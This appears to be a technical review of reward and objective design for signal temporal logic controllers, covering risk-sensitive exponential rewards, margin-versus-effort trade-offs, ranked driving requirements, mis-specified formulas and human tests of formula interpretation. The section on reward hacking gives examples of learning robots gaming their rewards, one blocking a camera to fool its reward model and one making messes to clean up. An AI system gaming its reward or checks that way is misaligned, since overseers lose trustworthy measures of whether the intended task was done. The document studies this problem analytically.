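| Policy | Expected robustness | Satisfaction probability | Expected reward at β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.50 | 100% | e²⁵ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Gamble | −0.36 | 10% | 0.1 · e⁴⁵ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |

The gamble earns almost 50 million times the reward of the certain success. It would still earn more if its chance of scoring +0.9 were three in a billion. A theorem by Aksaray and colleagues limits the loss in expected robustness to ln(n)/β for n time steps. This limit is zero for one step, but the actual loss is 0.86.

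For "always", the same error has the opposite effect. The worst outcomes dominate the expected value of the reward −e^(−βr), so A scores higher than B, whereas B scores higher under the reward for "eventually". Giving the worst outcomes this much weight doesn't maximize the probability of satisfaction either. Suppose one policy always violates an "always" formula by 0.01, and another satisfies it by 0.9 in 99% of runs and violates it by 0.5 in the rest. The first has an expected reward of about −1.6 and the second about −720 million, so the learner should choose the first, even though it never satisfies the formula.

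This makes the result for repeated visits, an "always" task, harder to interpret. The policy that reached 93.6% was trained with a reward that penalized the worst misses far more heavily than expected robustness would. This heavier penalty may have helped the policy as much as the partial credit did.

Its competitor's reward also differed from the satisfaction probability. It subtracts 1 for each window without the required visits and almost nothing for every other window, so the total penalty is roughly the number of missed windows. A policy that misses one window in half its runs has an average penalty of about 0.5. One that misses all 13 windows in a tenth of its runs has an average penalty of about 1.3 and ranks lower, although it satisfies the formula in 90% of runs instead of 50%.

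### The same exponential in risk theory

Economists and control theorists use this kind of exponential deliberately, to express an attitude to risk. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, study the quantity

(1/β) ln E[e^(βX)],

where X is the total reward of a run. Large positive values of β make it risk-seeking, and negative ones make it conservative. Near β = 0 it is the ordinary average, and as β goes to minus infinity it approaches the worst possible outcome. The gamble above has an average of −0.36, but its value is 0.85 at β = 50, close to its best outcome, and −0.50 at β = −50, its worst. In STL terms, the 2016 rewards for robustness are strongly risk-seeking for "eventually" and strongly risk-averse for "always". *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic (2026)* describes the same two attitudes and notes that the logarithm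 biases estimates based on samples.

Work on STL kept the exponential rewards without this interpretation. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) replaced the long state history with a few counters, which greatly reduced the number of states, but repeated the probability objective and its ln(n)/β bound. That bound fails too. With 11 steps and β = 50, it allows a loss of at most 0.05 in satisfaction probability. But for "eventually", a policy with ten good steps in half its runs earns more reward on average than one with three good steps in every run, as it does with the reward that Wang and colleagues use. Choosing the first policy lowers the satisfaction probability by 0.5.

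Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, exchange the logarithm and expectation in the same way. Wang and colleagues, who also use β = 50, came closest to noticing the effect. They observe that e^(βx) is very large for positive x and close to zero otherwise, and offer this as one reason why their two objectives gave such similar results, but they don't connect it to risk.

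The conservative version has a legitimate use, because it limits the probability of violation. For any β > 0,

Pr(ρ ≤ 0) ≤ E[e^(−βρ)],

since the exponential is at least 1 whenever ρ is zero or less, and positive otherwise. This is a case of Chernoff's bound, which Marthe and colleagues use to approximate the probability that a total reward falls below a threshold. The value of β matters a great deal. For B, the best choice is about 4.4, which limits the violation probability to 17%, compared with a true value of 10%. At β = 50 the limit is 14.8, which is useless for a probability. For A, the limit is 64% at β = 4.4 and approaches zero as β grows. Using 4.4 for both policies would therefore make B look safer than A.

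Marthe and colleagues prove that only finitely many policies are optimal as β varies. Their algorithm finds all of them, so the designer can compare each policy's bound without fixing β in advance. Their method uses rewards that add up over time, so applying it to STL would also require keeping track of how much of the formula the robot has satisfied.

### Setting a required probability

With enough memory, a learner can optimize the satisfaction probability exactly. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2021) adds a counter to the state for each part of the formula. For "visit the depot in every window of three steps", the counter resets at each visit and decreases by one at every other step. If it reaches zero, the robot has missed a window. A final flag records whether the whole formula still holds. The learner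 receives a reward of 1 at the end if the flag shows success and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward equals the satisfaction probability, with no exponential.

Kalagarla and colleagues use this to minimize a cost, such as fuel, while meeting a required probability of satisfaction. They note that the log-sum-exp formulation can't express such a constraint. Their method needs a finite set of states and allows at most two layers of temporal operators. It also treats near misses like any other failure, so it may have the search problem that Jones and colleagues found.

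*Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints (2017)* writes a similar requirement in terms of robustness, as

Pr(ρ > 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, this excludes B and C but allows A. The designer can then maximize expected robustness among the remaining policies, so that margins still count in the objective but cannot offset violations.

However, a high satisfaction probability can be fragile. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* shows that its stability under disturbances depends on how often the score is close to zero. A run can change from satisfying to violating only if the disturbance is large or the original score was small. A always scores 0.1, so if the real robot stops 0.15 m further from g than the model predicts, A's satisfaction probability drops from 100% to zero, while B still succeeds in 90% of runs.

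A designer who expects such errors can also require a margin, such as Pr(ρ ≥ 0.2) ≥ 0.85, which B meets and A doesn't. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes (2021)* takes a related approach by defining the risk that a random system fails to satisfy a formula robustly.

Bozkurt and colleagues include the margin in the probability. They treat each predicate value as if it contained random noise, so a value near zero counts as partly satisfied and a value far enough above zero counts as fully satisfied. In their worked example, the noise can reach 0.5 in either direction. If the formula is a single predicate, policy A has a satisfaction probability of 60% and policy B has 94%. With noise of at most 0.1, A has 100% and B has 90%. The ranking reverses at a noise limit of about 0.12, so the designer needs a realistic estimate of the noise to know which policy is more reliable.

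## Comfort, effort and speed left out of the formula

Raising a controller's robustness margin or its probability of satisfying the formula may make it use more energy or take longer. If the formula mentions neither energy nor travel time, they don't affect the robustness score, so maximizing the score doesn't limit them.

Suppose a car drives 30 m behind another, both at 20 m/s, and the formula requires a gap of at least 10 m at every moment from 2 to 10 seconds from now. If both cars hold their speed, the robustness is 20 m. If the car behind brakes at 8 m/s² for the first two seconds, the gap grows by 16 m and the robustness rises to 36 m. Maximizing robustness alone therefore makes the car brake at full force until it slows to 4 m/s, even though holding its speed would satisfy the formula. After that, every way of driving that keeps the gap at 46 m or more has the same robustness, however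 roughly the car speeds up again.

Pure maximization prefers a plan with a slightly larger margin, however uncomfortable, laborious or slow that plan is, and it ranks a smooth plan and a rough one equally if their margins are the same. Distance can fail to count in the same way, as when Singh and Saha's Swimmer drifted backwards with a good margin.

Formulas for drones often leave out energy use. *A Signal Temporal Logic Motion Planner for Bird Diverter Installation Tasks* (2022) explains that a multi-rotor needs less power as it speeds up from slow flight but much more at high speed, so it uses the least energy at a speed in between. Its planner adds a penalty for the squared difference between the drone's speed and this optimum. *Power Line Inspection Tasks with Multi-Aerial Robot Systems* (2023) instead uses squared acceleration as a proxy for energy and accepts lower robustness to reduce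 it. In both cases, the designer has to decide how much robustness to give up for a given energy saving.

### How the weight decides whether the robot arrives

Suppose the loading robot starts 10 m from g, has no obstacle to avoid and drives straight towards g. It enters the zone after 9 m, so a plan with margin r covers 9 + r metres. If effort is the square of the distance travelled, the weighted-sum problem is to minimize

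−αr + (9 + r)².

The slope of this expression is −α + 2(9 + r), which is zero at

r = α/2 − 9.

The margin can't exceed 1, because the robot is then at g.

| α | Margin r | Effort | Where the robot stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −1 | 64 | 2 m from g, outside the zone |
| 18 | 0 | 81 | on the edge of the zone |
| 19 | 0.5 | 90.25 | 0.5 m from g |
| 20 or more | 1 | 100 | at g |

Any weight below 18 produces a violation, and any weight above 20 produces the same plan as pure maximization, so a compromise that avoids a violation requires a weight between 18 and 20.

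The useful range of α also depends on the task. If the robot starts 12 m from g, the best margin is α/2 − 11. With a weight of 20, the robot reached g before, but now it ends 1 m outside the zone.

A weighted sum can also miss good compromises altogether, a drawback that Halder and colleagues mention in their 2026 paper on ranked requirements. Suppose a robot has only three possible plans:

| Plan | Margin | Effort |
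|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1 | 80 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 95 |
| Long | 1.0 | 100 |

The middle plan beats the short one only if α is above 50 and beats the long one only if α is below 8.3, so no weight α makes it the best plan. Yet a designer who needs a margin of 0.3 and wants to save effort would choose it.

### Requiring enough margin and then saving effort

The designer can get that plan by requiring r ≥ 0.3 and minimizing effort among the remaining plans. From 10 m away, the loading robot then drives 9.3 m and stops 0.7 m from g, with an effort of 86.5 compared with 100 at full margin. From 12 m away, it still stops 0.7 m from g, with an effort of 127.7.

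In this form, the threshold determines which plans are acceptable, and the effort term only chooses among them. A badly scaled effort term therefore can't cause a violation, and the designer doesn't need to decide how many units of effort a metre of margin is worth.

The designer must choose the threshold, but it has a physical meaning. If feedback keeps the robot within 0.15 m of its plan and the map gives the position of g to within 0.1 m, the two errors can add up to 0.25 m. A threshold of 0.3 m covers both and leaves a margin of 0.05 m.

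In *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Silano, Afifi and colleagues (2025) combine a threshold with a weighted sum. Their simulated drone hands tools to a worker on a power line. The planner minimizes weighted energy minus smoothed robustness, while requiring the smoothed robustness to be at least κ. The energy term adds motor power to the energy of the drone's motion. They describe κ as a safety margin in case the energy term outweighs robustness, and suggest choosing it with the smoothing error in mind. They use the smoothed robustness from Gilpin and colleagues, which never exceeds the exact robustness, so all of κ remains available for physical errors.

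A designer can also compare how much effort each threshold requires. *Dynamic Modeling and Robust Gait Optimization of a Compliant Worm Robot* (2026), which doesn't use STL, calculates the lowest cost of transport, a measure of the energy needed to travel, for a range of safety margins. The cost of transport rises abruptly beyond a margin of about 3.4 mm, so the designers chose that value. This method finds the largest margin before the abrupt rise, but that margin may be smaller than the errors require. The method also doesn't identify a threshold for the loading robot, because the robot's effort climbs steadily from 81 to 100 with no abrupt rise.

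### Comfort as another predicate

The designer can also write the missing quantity into the formula, as Silano and colleagues do for the worker's comfort. Their formula limits the drone's approach speed, and limits propeller speed to reduce noise and wind. The propeller limit is typically much lower than the motors can reach. The formula also lets the worker choose the direction of approach. However, these conditions are on the right-hand side of an "until" operator. Under the operator's usual definition, they must hold only at the instant that ends the wait, although Silano and colleagues intend them to hold for the whole approach.

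A comfort predicate competes with the others inside the minimum. Suppose the loading robot's effort must not exceed 95. The robustness is now

min(r, 95 − (9 + r)²),

which is highest at r = 0.71, where the effort is 94.3. The robot still uses nearly all the effort it is allowed, because effort affects the score only when it is the tighter requirement. Counting effort in hundreds moves the optimum to r = 0.12, as with any change of units.

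The effort limit also becomes as binding as the task. If the robot starts 12 m from g, it needs an effort of at least 121 to enter the zone, so it can't satisfy the formula. Maximizing robustness then balances the two violations. The robot stops 2.2 m from g, exceeds its effort limit by 1.2 and doesn't load anything. A designer who would rather exceed the limit and finish the job has to treat effort as a preference.

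### Capping the reward for margin

Another remedy keeps robustness in the objective but stops rewarding it beyond some value. *Trajectory Planning with Signal Temporal Logic Costs using Deterministic Path Integral Optimization* (Halder, Homburger and colleagues, 2025) names two common choices of cost. One is −ρ, which rewards every increase in margin. The other is −min(0, ρ), which penalizes violations and is zero for every satisfying plan.

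With the second cost, the loading robot stops at the edge of the zone for every α of 18 or more. The cap keeps an excessive weight from making the robot drive to g, but the weight can still be too small. With α = 16, the robot stops 1 m outside the zone.

Capping the cost at zero also leaves no margin. In one test problem from the 2025 paper, the goal was to make a number as high as possible after ten steps while keeping it below 1 at two or more time steps. With the capped cost, four of the five solvers returned plans with a robustness of 0.0, and an ordinary gradient method violated the formula by 2.5. The designer can keep a margin by setting the cap at 0.3 instead. The loading robot then stops with a margin of exactly 0.3 for every α of 18.6 or more.

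The shape of the penalty matters too. Some planners charge for the square of the shortfall. For a preferred margin of 0.3 and a weight w, the loading robot minimizes w(0.3 − r)² + (9 + r)² when r is below 0.3, which gives

r = (0.3w − 9)/(w + 1).

The margin is 0.21 at w = 100 and −0.14 at w = 20. A squared penalty is very weak near the preferred value, so the robot always stops a little short of that value and is certain to reach the zone only when w ≥ 30.

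Two recent methods for learning robot behaviour use tanh as a gradual cap to stop large robustness values from dominating the reward. *Video2STL* (2026) divides the robustness of each formula by a typical value from its data, applies tanh and averages the results. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) adds weighted tanh terms for safety, tracking and gait. Raising robustness from one to two times the typical value increases its tanh by 0.20, while raising it from two to three times increases it by only 0.03.

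But tanh also limits the penalty for a violation. Suppose a robot violates one of its three formulas by three times that formula's typical value and satisfies each of the other two by three times theirs. Its average reward is 0.33, while a robot that satisfies all three by 0.3 times their typical values gets only 0.29.

### Clearance and jerk in simulated traffic

In *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty*, Manas and Paschke (2026) combine a required margin with a capped preference and measure clearance and comfort in the same runs. Their planner controls a simulated car among 1 to 12 other road users. Every 0.1 seconds, it plans the next three seconds, usually by solving an optimization problem.

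The hard constraints require at least 1.5 m of clearance, plus a 0.3 m buffer, from every predicted position of every other vehicle. If a vehicle may either yield or proceed, the plan must be safe in both cases. Speed may not exceed 25 m/s, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, may not exceed 6 m/s³. The soft terms penalize the squared shortfall below a preferred clearance of 6 m, and speeds above 20 m/s. Increasing clearance beyond 6 m or slowing below 20 m/s does not reduce these penalties further. If the solver fails, the planner drops the soft terms and tries again with all the hard constraints.

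They ran seven planners in six scenarios, including a highway merge, a difficult left turn and a road with a no-passing zone. Each planner drove 50 randomized trials per scenario, which makes 2,100 in total. A trial counted as a success only if the car came within 5 m of its goal at a reasonable speed, without a collision, a rule violation or a planning failure. Three of the planners differ mainly in how they treat the requirements:

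| Planner | Success | Rule violations | Collisions | Mean smallest clearance (m) | Mean jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft terms only | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 5.60 | 4.09 |
| Hard constraints only | 98.7% | 0% | 0% | 4.39 | 4.37 |
| Both | 99.3% | 0% | 0% | 5.87 | 4.04 |

The planner with only soft terms kept more clearance on average than the one with only hard constraints, but was the only one of the three to collide. Most of its failures came from the left turn, where it reached the goal in every trial but broke a rule in 38% of them and collided in 18%. Its higher average clearance didn't prevent violations when progress could outweigh clearance.

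In these scenarios, adding the soft terms to the hard constraints raised the mean smallest clearance by 34% and lowered jerk by 8%. The success rates differed by only two trials out of 300.

A fourth planner solved mathematically the same problem as the combined planner but lacked a method for speeding up the calculation, so it reached the solver's time limit more often. Its mean smallest clearance was 6.25 m and its jerk was 4.03 m/s³. The solver alone can therefore cause a clearance difference of 0.4 m, but this is much smaller than the 1.5 m gained from the soft terms.

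Manas and Paschke averaged clearance and jerk only over trials that the planner completed, because a planner that gives up before it meets any traffic would otherwise look safe and comfortable. One of the other planners had the lowest jerk, 3.76 m/s³, but gave up in 44.3% of its trials.

The experiment didn't test a planner that maximizes clearance without a cap, so it doesn't show how much comfort the 6 m cap preserved. The reported jerk covers only speeding up and slowing down. The model has no explicit limit on sideways acceleration, and Manas and Paschke say that adding one would lower the success rate in tight turns. The hard constraints protect the car only if the predictions are right.

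### Ranking requirements instead of weighing them

When a planner can't meet all of its hard constraints, it has no plan to return, but it can still find one if the requirements are ranked. In a lexicographic order, the planner first minimizes violation of the most important requirement and uses less important ones only to break ties. If a gate keeps the loading robot 1.2 m from g, a threshold of 0.3 imposed as a hard constraint makes the problem infeasible. A planner that ranks the threshold first and effort second drives to the gate and stops.

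Halder and colleagues' 2026 planner uses such an order for cars. It is meant as a fallback for situations in which an ordinary planner finds no trajectory that meets every requirement, and an operator or an automated check should approve its manoeuvres. In their experiments it had 12 requirements, from most to least important:

1. Stay within the limits on velocity and steering angle.
2. Don't collide.
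3. Move aside and slow down for a nearby ambulance.
4. Keep a fixed minimum distance from obstacles.
5. Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, unless it has just cut in.
6. Stay in the lane.
7. Keep out of an intersection while another vehicle has priority.
8. Obey the speed limit.
9. Obey the speed limit (the paper prints the same formula twice).
10. Keep traffic flowing, unless a slow vehicle is ahead.
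11. Keep forward and sideways acceleration within comfortable limits.
12. Be at the scheduled position at the end of the plan.

Comfort ranks eleventh and progress last, so the car may brake as hard as necessary to avoid a collision but not to keep to its schedule. The penalty for each requirement is zero once the car satisfies it. The planner therefore doesn't sacrifice comfort for extra clearance, but it also leaves no margin unless the designer builds one into the requirement.

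The planner measures a violation by combining its size and duration, whereas ordinary robustness ignores duration. A weight sets how much duration counts, so the method still needs some tuning within each requirement.

Ranking by exact costs is too sensitive to tiny differences. Halder and colleagues give an example in which costs of 3.005 and 100 rank above costs of 3.006 and 2, because the first cost takes priority. They therefore divide each cost into levels. Level 0 means no violation, and higher levels cover ranges of increasing severity. Small differences within a level no longer count, so a less important requirement can then determine the ranking. The first two requirements have a single violation level, and the other ten have 31 each.

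The planner then packs all the levels into one whole number, with the most important requirement in the leading binary digits. In an example with a broken-down vehicle on the road, avoiding a collision comes first with one digit, progress second with three and staying in the lane third with two. The number is

32 × collision level + 4 × progress level + lane level.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Number |
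|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes it and stays out of the lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The digits for lower-ranked requirements can never add up to one unit of a higher-ranked requirement. The trajectory with the smallest number is therefore always the best in the ranking, and an ordinary single-objective solver can search for it. For all 12 requirements, the number has 52 binary digits.

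The number jumps from level to level, so gradients are useless. The solver makes random changes to a sequence of control inputs, simulates each version and moves towards those with the lowest cost. It repeats this 20 times, shrinking the changes and reducing the number of samples from 1,000 to 100, then returns the best trajectory found. The earlier solver, from 2025, always penalized the square of the inputs. The new one fades this penalty out, so effort doesn't influence the result unless a requirement covers it.

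Halder and colleagues tested the levels on 10,000 small problems with known optimal solutions. More levels brought the result closer to the exact ranking. With 40 or more levels in total, dividing them evenly among the requirements worked best of the simple rules they tried.

They then used traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of motion-planning benchmarks. In one, the car had to turn left at a busy intersection while an ambulance approached from behind. The car moved aside, returned to its lane and began to cross. When an impatient driver cut in, the car braked hard and then followed that driver through. The hard braking was consistent with the intended priorities, which rank collision avoidance above comfort.

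The usual way to solve a ranked problem is to optimize one requirement at a time and fix each result before moving on. In a test on 1,750 scenarios, this approach found no solution in 51.3% of them, because it discarded every sample that failed to match the earlier results. In the remaining scenarios, its solutions and the new method's were nearly equal in quality, but it took 4.9 s on average, compared with 0.38 s for the new method. With about the same number of samples, the new solver did at least as well as each of five alternatives in 74% to 93% of scenarios.

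The planner is still too slow for its 0.2 s time step. It also assumed that other vehicles would keep a constant velocity. The comparison covers cost and solving time, so it doesn't show how comfortable the rides were.

A strict ranking can also be too rigid, since a rise of just one level in lane-keeping outweighs any amount of discomfort. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, uses a rulebook, which can leave some pairs of objectives unranked. It gives an objective a weight of 2ᵐ if m others have lower priority. In a complete ranking, these weights are guaranteed to preserve the order only if each objective is scored simply as violated or not. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) doesn't fix an order. When the constraints can't all be met, its planner looks for compromises in which no road user's objective can improve without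 making another's worse.

### When a large margin is worth its cost

All these methods save effort by giving up margin, which can be a mistake. A plan that minimizes effort subject to a minimum margin usually ends up with exactly that margin. If the designer expects errors of up to 0.3 m and the real error is 0.4 m away from g, the loading robot misses the zone, though at full margin it would still be inside. Designers rarely know all the errors in advance, so they have good reason to aim above the calculated threshold.

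How large the margin should be depends on how bad a failure is. Raising the loading robot's margin from 0.3 m to the full 1 m takes 13.5 more units of effort. If a failure only means driving the route again, which takes 86.5 units, the extra margin is worthwhile when it lowers the failure rate by at least 16 percentage points. If a failure does damage equivalent to 10,000 units of effort, a reduction of 0.14 percentage points is enough.

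The designer can also keep the threshold and add a modest reward for extra margin, as Silano and colleagues do. With r ≥ 0.3, the loading robot stops at a margin of 0.5 when α = 19, and at 0.3 instead of outside the zone when α = 16. The weight then affects only how much extra margin the robot keeps.

Extra clearance is less useful if the robot has to drive faster to get it. Suppose a detour adds 0.5 m of clearance, but the robot must drive it at 3 m/s instead of 2 m/s to meet its deadline. If it can brake at 2 m/s², its stopping distance grows from 1 m to 2.25 m. The detour protects better if the robot drifts sideways, but makes a collision more likely if someone steps into its path.

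## Formulas that do not say what was meant

A real system may satisfy its formula exactly, with a good margin and acceptable trade-offs, and still not do what the designer wanted, because the formula may allow behaviour nobody intended. The Swimmer could drift backwards without violating its formula, and the idle delivery robot satisfied its rule without delivering anything. Both formulas were easy to write and looked reasonable.

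### Four ways to write the wrong formula

**Wrong nesting.** A robot starts 6 m from a checkpoint g and patrols for 60 seconds. It should come within 1 m of g at least once in every 10 seconds:

always[0,50] eventually[0,10] (1 − |p − g| ≥ 0)

If the designer swaps the two operators, the formula requires only a single unbroken stay of 10 seconds. A robot that waits at checkpoint g from t = 20 to t = 30 and then returns to its start satisfies it, but is away from g for most of the last half-minute. In logics without time limits, where trajectories are infinite, the swapped formula is stricter, because a robot that eventually stays at g forever also keeps visiting it. With bounded windows, satisfying the swapped formula no longer guarantees that the original is satisfied.

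A formula can set the wrong time window. Suppose a robot must spend 2 seconds at a loading arm before it switches off at t = 10. The correct formula is "eventually[0,8] always[0,2] within 1 m of the arm", because the windows of nested operators add up. A designer who copies the deadline into the formula writes "eventually[0,10]" instead of "eventually[0,8]". A robot that starts 10 m away and drives at 1 m/s can satisfy this formula by arriving just as the arm switches off and waiting there until t = 12.

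A formula can omit a condition that the designer intended. Suppose a robot should collect a parcel from a shelf and take it to a table 8 m away. The formula "eventually[0,60] at the shelf and eventually[0,60] at the table" does not require the robot to visit the shelf first. A robot that starts at the table and drives to the shelf satisfies it without delivering the parcel. The designer should have written "eventually[0,30] (at the shelf and eventually[0,30] at the table)".

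A formula may constrain a sensor reading when the requirement is about the physical quantity. For example, a heating controller must keep a room between 20 and 24 °C, but the formula uses the thermostat reading. If the thermostat hangs above the radiator, it can show 22 °C throughout while the room stays at 16 °C. A learning system may also find ways to influence the reading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions a robot that moved between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, which tricked the model that computed its reward.

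The table lists each trajectory's scores under the formula as written and under the one the designer meant. "At" a place means within 1 m of it.

| Error | Score, as written | Score, as meant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nesting | 1 m | −5 m |
| Wrong time window | 1 m | −1 m |
| Missing condition | 1 m | −3 m |
| Sensor reading | 2 °C | −4 °C |

All four trajectories get the highest score the written formula allows, so maximizing robustness gives a controller no basis for choosing a better one. An overly strict formula is easier to notice because the solver finds either no plan or an obviously strange one.

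### Whether temporal-logic rewards answer reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without the intended behaviour. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, give the example of an office robot that earns a reward for each mess it cleans up and so learns to make messes first. They blame hand-made rewards, which often add up weighted terms such as the distances to a goal and to an obstacle, and propose computing rewards from formulas instead. A policy that maximizes a weighted sum need not complete the task, whereas positive robustness implies that the formula holds. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) repeats the argument and states that a positive value "guarantees" satisfaction.

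In the office example, the robot can still satisfy the formula "eventually pick up some rubbish" by dropping rubbish and picking it up again. To exclude this, the designer has to think of it and add "never drop rubbish", but a designer who thought of it could equally have added a hand-made penalty for dropping rubbish.

Both papers use truncated linear temporal logic, which resembles STL and uses the same minimums and maximums but does not require time limits. In the 2016 simulations, an arm with three joints had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In a harder task, it had to visit three goals in order while avoiding three obstacles. Li and colleagues compared robustness with two hand-made rewards, one with fixed bonuses and penalties and one based on weighted distances. After tuning, the weighted-distance reward did about as well as robustness in the easier task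 but considerably worse in the harder one. The fixed-bonus reward did not produce a useful policy in the harder task.

They also trained a physical Baxter robot to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the gripper to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, stay closed until then and stay open afterwards. Training took 80 rounds of 10 attempts, with each attempt lasting about six seconds. The robot succeeded in all 10 test trials, but when trained with a hand-made reward instead, it did not learn when to open the gripper. With only 10 trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence.

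These results suggest that robustness can be a better training signal than a weighted sum. They provide little evidence about whether the formulas captured the intended tasks, because Li and colleagues compared the learning curves using the formula's own robustness. They did not track the bread, so the toaster formula describes only the gripper, and a robot with an empty gripper could satisfy it equally well. The ten physical trials come closest to testing whether the robot did what was intended.

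A robustness score matches its formula only if the formula is translated correctly. For "never touch the table or the toaster", the robustness is the smaller of the two clearances, but the 2016 paper prints the larger. With that version, a gripper 2 cm inside the toaster and 10 cm above the table would score +10 on this part instead of −2. This may be a misprint, since Li and colleagues say they derived the reward directly from the formula's rules.

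The 2017 paper has a similar problem. A simulated vehicle had to reach a goal at some time and always avoid an obstacle. For this task, Li and colleagues print a smoothed reward that takes a smooth minimum over all time steps for both conditions. For the goal condition, this gives the score for "always in the goal", so the reward is negative for any vehicle that starts outside the goal. The vehicle still learned to complete the task, and the paper's learning curves use the exact robustness.

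### Two kinds of agreement

Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards helps to separate what the guarantee covers from what it leaves open. Let J₁(π) be the expected value of policy π under the reward used for training, and J₂(π) its expected value under the reward the designer really cares about. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

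J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the training reward but makes the true result worse. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it gets a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. If it is rewarded equally for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, although the reward still omits the kitchen.

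For the patrol robot, let J₁ be the score under the swapped formula and J₂ the score under the intended one. Let π drive back and forth at 1 m/s between g and a point 3 m away, and let π′ make the single long stay.

| Policy | Swapped formula (J₁) | Intended formula (J₂) |
|---|---|---|
| π, regular visits | −2 m | 1 m |
| π′, one long stay | 1 m | −5 m |

The two scores are therefore hackable, although each is sound for its own formula. Li and colleagues compare the training reward with the formula it came from. If J₂ is the robustness of that formula, J₁ and J₂ are identical and no reversal can occur. Their argument does not rule out a reversal when J₂ represents what the designer wants.

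Even with the right formula, expected robustness and satisfaction probability can be hackable, meaning that one can rise while the other falls. The loading robot's policy B had a higher average robustness than policy A but satisfied the formula less often. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid this problem with a reward whose maximum total is 1. Any policy that reaches this total satisfies the formula with probability 1, but the formula may still not express the intended requirement.

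Skalse and colleagues also prove that few pairs of rewards are unhackable. Over all stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Other unhackable pairs exist for a finite set of policies. The proofs assume a finite system and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Robustness depends on the whole trajectory, so the theorems don't apply to it directly, but the definition of unhackability does.

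A hackable reward doesn't always lead to bad behaviour, because the learner may never find the policies that exploit it. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on imperfect rewards led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. They recommend validating a learned policy before deployment.

### Whether people can tell what a formula allows

To validate a formula by reading it, a person must work out which trajectories satisfy it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 people on this, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 combinations of a formula and a starting position in a grid version of capture the flag. For each combination, they had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win the game, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

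On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. They tended to call formulas valid, and on formulas that allowed a loss they were wrong more often than right. Wrongly calling a formula valid is the more dangerous mistake, because the fault then goes uncorrected.

Translating the formulas into English or showing them as decision trees did not significantly change accuracy. Participants more familiar with formal methods were slightly more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.28, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable and found that none had tested that claim on people.

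Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether drawing trajectories would help people judge formulas. Each of the 55 participants judged ten formulas in a similar game with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group just read the formulas. The other two had to draw three winning trajectories that satisfied the formula before answering "valid", or one losing trajectory before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked whether each drawing satisfied the formula.

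| Group | Accuracy | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, but guessing would give 50%, so this isn't a clear improvement over the earlier 45%. Without feedback, 34% of the drawn trajectories did not satisfy the formula.

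The drawing task may also have encouraged participants to look for winning trajectories, although three of these don't show that all the others win. Looking for a losing trajectory would have been more useful, because a single one proves that the formula is invalid. One participant did this by imagining a robot that was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to find such counterexamples, and testing whether lawyers or auditors do better.

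Both studies come from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and used simple grids with stationary opponents. Most participants were new to the task and practised for only one session. Engineers who know their system may do better, but they face more complicated formulas and movements.

### Generating trajectories to inspect

In trace synthesis, a computer produces trajectories that satisfy a formula so that the designer can examine them. *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications* (Sato, An and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this, developed after work on STL versions of traffic scenarios from ISO 34502, a safety standard for automated driving. In a simplified scenario, the gap between two cars in the same lane had to fall to 10 m or less within 9 seconds and stay there for at least one second.

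In some early trajectories, one car instantly jumped past the other or drove far above the legal speed limit. The researchers added conditions that the rear car must stay behind the front car and that both must drive at between 2 and 27 m/s. These conditions make little difference when checking recorded traffic, because real cars meet them anyway. A formula that works well for monitoring can therefore be too weak for synthesis, where the solver can return any trajectory that the formula and the model allow.

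The method turns the formula and a simple vehicle model into a mixed-integer program. The solver chooses the boundaries of up to N time intervals, within which each part of the formula keeps the same truth value, instead of checking the formula at fixed time steps. A small N keeps the program small, so Sato and colleagues recommend starting with a small N and raising it until the solver finds a trajectory.

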